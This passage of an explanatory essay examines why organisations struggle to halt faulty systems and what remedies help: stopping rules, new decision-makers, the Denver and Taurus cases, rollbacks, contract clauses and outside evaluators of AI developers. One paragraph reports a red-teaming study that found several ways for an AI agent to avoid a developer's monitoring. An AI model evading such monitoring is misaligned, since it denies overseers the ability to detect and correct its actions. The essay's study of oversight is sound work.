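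Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust. Both companies disclosed their summer halts only after starting them, and OpenAI waited five days to announce its September halt. In Fudenberg and Koh's racing model, such delays can lead firms to abandon restraint. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. All four halts in 2026 were largely at the companies' discretion, whereas Anthropic's old policy was at least meant to be predictable.

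Amodei's proposals hint at how much competition limits what a company will do alone. He wants all developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days on its own. The company may have chosen a shorter wait partly to test the idea before committing to more. But the gap also fits the reasoning behind the February change, that Anthropic can be only so cautious while its rivals keep going.

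Anthropic could face a harder test in January. If it decides that its safeguards are still not good enough, it will have to extend the delay with no incident to cite as a reason, while competitors may be training their next models and its lead, if it has one, is shrinking.

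## What makes it easier to stop

Each pressure to keep a faulty system running needs a different remedy. If somebody else made the decision, they might overrule a manager who can't let go of the $30m, but the firm would still owe the fees under a take-or-pay contract. Psychologists have tested remedies for bias in experiments, but the evidence for the other remedies comes mainly from individual cases and arithmetic.

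| Remedy | Pressure it counters | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping rule fixed in advance | Attachment to past decisions | Experiments, mixed results |
| A different person decides | Attachment to past decisions | Experiments and a few field studies, mixed results |
| Staged release with a tested rollback | Disruption from switching off | Cases and arithmetic |
| Fallback kept in service | Cost of rebuilding | Cases and arithmetic |
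| Right to suspend a contract | Committed costs | Arithmetic |
| Outsiders with access | Distorted or hidden information | A few early examples |
| Outsiders with authority | Harm that falls on others, rivalry | Cases |

### Stopping rules

A firm with a stopping rule decides in advance what result will make it stop the deployment. Before launch, the insurer could decide to switch its system off if errors cost more than $4m in a quarter, the point at which the system stops paying for itself.

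In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared six ways to discourage people from putting more money into a failing investment. Three worked, according to the summary in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, by Pala, Vriens and Vennix. People invested less after bad news if they had set minimum targets and missing them would trigger a change of policy, if they felt less need to justify their first choice, or if they expected others to judge how they reached the decision. Listing the advantages and disadvantages of each option did not help, nor did telling people that their decisions revealed their ability. People invested more when they expected others to judge the results of their first investment.

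The finding about judging the process appealed to managers because it is easy to apply, but it has not held up well. Other researchers repeated the experiment with materials as close to the original as they could make them, then again with more people and stronger instructions. They found no effect of accountability in either experiment.

In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) found that senior executives strongly tended to stay with failing new products. The researchers tested five ways to counter this. Two gave the executives better information, by stressing either the possible losses or what else the money could earn. Two others committed the executives at launch to a stopping rule, either one set for them or one they set themselves. The fifth gave the later decision to a new person.

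Better information and rules that executives wrote for themselves did little to reduce the bias toward continuing. A predetermined rule or a new decision-maker worked best, though neither removed the bias completely. Pala and colleagues attribute this to managers distorting new information to justify what they have already decided. If so, fixing a firm's distorted error reports would solve only part of the problem, because managers could still misinterpret accurate ones.

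Pala and colleagues got a more hopeful result when they tested the effect of information in their own experiment. Students acting as board members of an imaginary supermarket chain backed a discount strategy, learned that it was doing badly, and chose how much of €1m to invest in it next. Those given no help invested an average of €624,000, compared with €489,000 for those given a list of important business factors and €433,000 for those given a diagram of how such factors affect one another. The experiment included only 116 students, and the overall difference in investment narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.061). It also can't show which amount was right, because the case did not establish what the strategy would earn.

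Executives' own rules may have failed because a person who writes a rule can also drop it. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that some of the executives in the 1997 study ignored theirs. Anthropic also wrote its own rule, a 2023 promise to pause, and rewrote it in February 2026. It may have had good reasons, but a firm can nearly always find reasons to change a rule when the rule becomes hard to follow.

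The insurer's rule would therefore be stronger if the board set the $4m limit and someone outside the claims department measured the errors. The board could still overrule it, but would have to do so openly. A limit based on usage would not protect the insurer, because staff can inflate usage.

### Who decides

In Guenzel's merger study, sunk costs mattered less after the chief executive who made a purchase had left. That gives firms some reason to have one executive approve a deployment and another decide each year whether to renew it.

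An experiment by Biyalogorsky and colleagues suggests who the second executive should be. About 130 MBA students assessed a new product and later received bad news about it. They also saw what the firm could expect to earn by continuing and by using the assets elsewhere, and leaving the market was clearly better. The researchers varied how responsible participants felt for the launch and how promising the product had looked at first.

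People who felt more responsible were more likely to continue, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for each person's current beliefs about the product. The main cause of persistence was early optimism, which affected how people interpreted the new figures. Participants who had little responsibility for the launch but started with a favourable opinion behaved like the responsible ones.

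The insurer should therefore give the decision to someone who had no view of the system beforehand, not to a deputy who sat through the same enthusiastic presentations. Such a person will know less about claims, which is a real drawback, and may depend on the original team for explanations. Biyalogorsky and colleagues caution that this was one laboratory study and that all its participants had some involvement in the launch.

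Results outside the laboratory are mixed. In a working organisation, Dunegan found conditional support for giving the later decision to somebody else, but none for another common recommendation, reducing the risk of failure. Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite a study of commercial lending in which changing the decision-maker reduced escalation but did not eliminate it. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, records a mixed result for a 2022 test of whether changing responsibility helps.

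A successor can also inherit the commitment. *Vicarious entrapment* gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who took over a commitment of 16,000 American troops in Vietnam from John Kennedy, a fellow Democrat. Near the end of Johnson's presidency, there were 537,000. Politics had a lot to do with that increase, so the example shows only that a new leader won't necessarily make a different decision.

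It may sometimes even be better to keep the same decision maker. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, presented the first decision to some people as a real option, meaning an investment that buys the right to decide again later. When bad news came, those people saw it as more negative and more important than others did, and escalated less. An executive who approves "a six-month trial, to be judged on wrongful refusals in June" knows in advance which figure matters, unlike one who approves "our move to AI".

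### How Denver changed course

Montealegre and Keil (2000) found that stopping a large project takes several steps. Their study of the baggage system at Denver's new airport, *De-Escalating Information Technology Projects*, divides the city's change of course into four phases: recognising the problem, re-examining the plan, finding an alternative, and carrying out the exit. Their article *Cutting Your Losses*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, retells the story for managers.

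Denver began building the airport in 1989 and planned to open it in autumn 1993. In April 1992 it gave the engineering company BAE a $175.6m contract for an automated baggage system serving every airline. About 3,100 computer-controlled carts would move more than 1,000 bags a minute. The design had no meaningful backup, according to *Denver Airport Baggage Handling System*, a page in SEBoK, an online guide to systems engineering.

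Denver recognized how serious its new airport's baggage problems were only after a public failure. In April 1994, after construction problems and trouble with the baggage system had already delayed the opening, the city invited reporters to watch a test with 7,000 bags. So much went wrong that the test had to stop, and reporters saw clothes lying under the tracks. Mayor Wellington Webb postponed the opening indefinitely, but he also recommitted to the system, declaring that the airport would not open until the baggage system worked.

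Re-examination began with the cost of waiting. The city had to repay the airport's bonds, and each day of delay cost it about $1m, so six months of waiting would cost more than the whole $175.6m baggage contract. Seeing this large, avoidable cost changed the question from how to finish the baggage system to how to open the airport, even though the contract itself was as expensive as before.

The city then needed another way to move bags. An outside consultant made it acceptable to propose an ordinary system of workers driving propane-powered tugs and carts. City staff could have thought of this themselves, but the consultant could recommend it without having to defend the original decision.

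In the last phase, Webb had to get others to accept the exit. The city blamed BAE and described the carts as a temporary backup, so nobody had to admit they were a replacement. But Webb had not prepared United Airlines, which had put a lot of work into automation and tried to block the plan. After negotiations, United kept a smaller, semi-automated system for its concourse. The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late and close to $2bn over budget. According to SEBoK, automated baggage handling ended in August 2005, so the exit took another ten years to complete.

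#### A fallback in London

Montealegre and Keil's account of the London Stock Exchange's Taurus project shows the value of an older system that still works. Taurus was meant to settle share trades without paper. The first cost estimate, in 1986, was £6m. By the time the exchange cancelled the project in March 1993, the exchange had spent more than £80m on it, and securities firms had spent an estimated £400m preparing for it.

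The chief executive, Peter Rawlins, had doubted Taurus since arriving in 1989 but left it alone for three years. In autumn 1992 he refused to approve more staff or money and commissioned a review from an outside firm, which estimated that Taurus needed another three years. He then hired a second firm, which had been helping to run the project, so that the board could not dismiss the first report. That firm estimated at least 15 months of work plus a year of testing.

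The two reports allowed Rawlins to tell the board that the exchange could manage with Talisman, its system from 1979, because "it is cheap, cheerful, and it bloody well works". A simpler replacement could follow later. Rawlins also offered to take the blame and resigned on the day the board met, but had already been planning to leave that year. Much of this account comes from Rawlins's own recollections.

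Saving face made both exits easier, which fits Simonson and Staw's finding that people invest less in a failing project when they have less need to justify themselves. But it is an unattractive remedy, since Denver saved face partly by blaming a contractor. A firm could do better by rewarding people who stop for good reasons. Biyalogorsky and colleagues mention a former Eastman Kodak chief executive who counted a product team as a success when it rightly gave up on an idea.

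Both projects ended, so they cannot show whether similar steps fail elsewhere. Berente, who co-wrote a review of hundreds of papers on such projects, also doubts that Denver was simply a case of people being irrational. *When commitment to failing projects is perfectly rational*, from Mendoza College of Business, describes the review's four standards by which people justify long projects, and economic return is only one of them. An official who judges the airport by another standard may not be swayed by a cost of $1m a day.

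### Keeping a way back

Denver and London abandoned unfinished systems, but an insurer whose system is already running has to keep processing claims while it investigates. It therefore needs to prepare a way to return to its previous process before anything goes wrong.

One way to make stopping easier is to release the system in stages. If three months of ordinary use would reveal the error rate, the insurer expects to lose $2m by running the system on all claims during that time, so running it and then deciding is worth $0. Starting with a tenth of claims cuts the expected loss to $0.2m and raises the total value to $1.8m, compared with $1m for pausing.

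The calculation assumes that a firm learns as much from a tenth of the claims as from all of them, which is doubtful for rare faults. If a fault affects one claim in 10,000 and the small release covers 10,000 claims, there is a 37% chance that the fault never appears. A release that looks clean at one stage can therefore fail at the next, so the firm still has to be able to return to its earlier system. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o in about a day because it had kept that version. A firm can test its own rollback by switching the AI off in one office for a day and timing the recovery.

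A fallback is worth most while the firm is unsure of the system. An intact fallback was worth $6m to the insurer when errors were equally likely to be cheap or expensive, but it would be worth only $0.2m if the chance of expensive errors were 10%. So the insurer has good reason to pay people to keep handling some claims until it knows the error rate, and much less reason afterwards.

Contracts can also preserve the choice to pause. Under the take-or-pay contract, the insurer's pause was worth −$5m. If a clause suspended the $3m fee during a one-quarter investigation, the pause would be worth −$2m. If the insurer could also cancel without charge when the investigation found expensive errors, the pause would be worth +$1m again. The insurer should be willing to pay up to $6m for both rights, though a supplier with its own computing bills may want more.

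The parties would also have to agree on what triggers the clause. Suppliers will resist a clause that any complaint can trigger, and buyers gain little from one that requires the supplier to admit a fault. An obvious compromise is to use an error rate measured by a third party. There is no good evidence yet on whether firms with such clauses pause more often.

### Outsiders with access

None of these remedies would help if the insurer bore only half of the harm, because it would then earn more by continuing than by pausing. Even a new executive with accurate figures and the right to suspend the contract without penalty would continue, unless someone else could impose a cost or order a halt.

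AI developers have begun to give outsiders access, but mostly just to inspect information. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines part of Anthropic's February risk report. For this review, METR saw a version of the report with five passages that the public could not read, saw a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. That is more than most outsiders get, though Anthropic supplied all of it.

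Anthropic went further in October 2026, when *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

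Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have also agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

None of these evaluators or auditors is known to have the power to order a halt. They can find a problem and report it to the company, and in some cases to the public, but the company decides what to do. Regulators have stronger powers. California, for example, suspended Cruise's permits and barred Waymo from its freeways.

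Evaluators who have access to a company but no authority over it can still change what it does. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes three weeks of testing in which researchers found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs. It now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI could make that change without stopping its work, and a recommendation to stop a profitable product would be a much harder test of an evaluator's influence.

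Embedded evaluators could also help with rivalry by exposing the secret racing that undermines restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. To do so, they would need to be free to report promptly on unreleased models, and requests to delay publication make that harder.

Giving outside evaluators access creates a security risk, because an evaluator with access to several developers' unreleased work would be an attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

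### Stopping too readily

A firm can also stop a system it should have kept. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester distinguish between persisting with a failing project and abandoning a promising one too early. In two experiments with innovation managers, they found that these mistakes affect later persistence differently. The second mistake is harder to notice because nobody sees the profits or customer benefits that a cancelled system would have brought.

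Research on escalation has mostly measured how often people stick with failing projects. Biyalogorsky and colleagues, for example, gave participants a product they should have dropped and counted how many kept it. A remedy that made people abandon every project at the first bad news would score perfectly on that test. A fairer experiment would give half the participants a sound project going through a bad quarter and count how many dropped it.

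A firm can afford more false alarms when pauses cost less. In the original example, a false alarm costs the insurer $3m: $1m for the investigation and $2m in lost profit while a sound system is off. A justified pause saves $17m, because the insurer spends $1m to avoid losing $18m over three quarters. The insurer could therefore have five false alarms for every real fault and still save money overall.

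That margin disappears if the insurer loses $4m of business in each quarter without AI. A false alarm then costs $7m. A justified pause saves only $5m, because the system stays off for all three quarters and the insurer loses $12m of business. Pausing therefore loses money overall even with only one false alarm for each real fault. A firm with a cheap fallback can stop more often on weak evidence.

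Stopping can hurt customers too. If the AI pays valid claims weeks sooner than staff would, a needless pause delays those payments, and so does waiting for near-certainty before adopting it. If harm appears only once a system is in use, as in Gans's model, slow adoption also delays learning about that harm.

Rigid rules do the most damage when a fault can be fixed. Suppose the insurer's investigation finds expensive errors that a $3m repair would make cheap. The repaired system would earn $4m over its remaining two quarters, so repairing it is $1m better than stopping for good. If the system had two years left instead, the repair would be $13m better. Under a rule that requires withdrawal at the $4m limit, the insurer would forgo that gain. It could instead use the limit to trigger a pause, with a date by which someone must choose between repair, rollback and withdrawal.

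Who can order a halt also matters. An executive whose bonus depends on the system will tend to wait too long, while an auditor who is blamed for accidents but not for the benefits people go without will tend to stop it too early.
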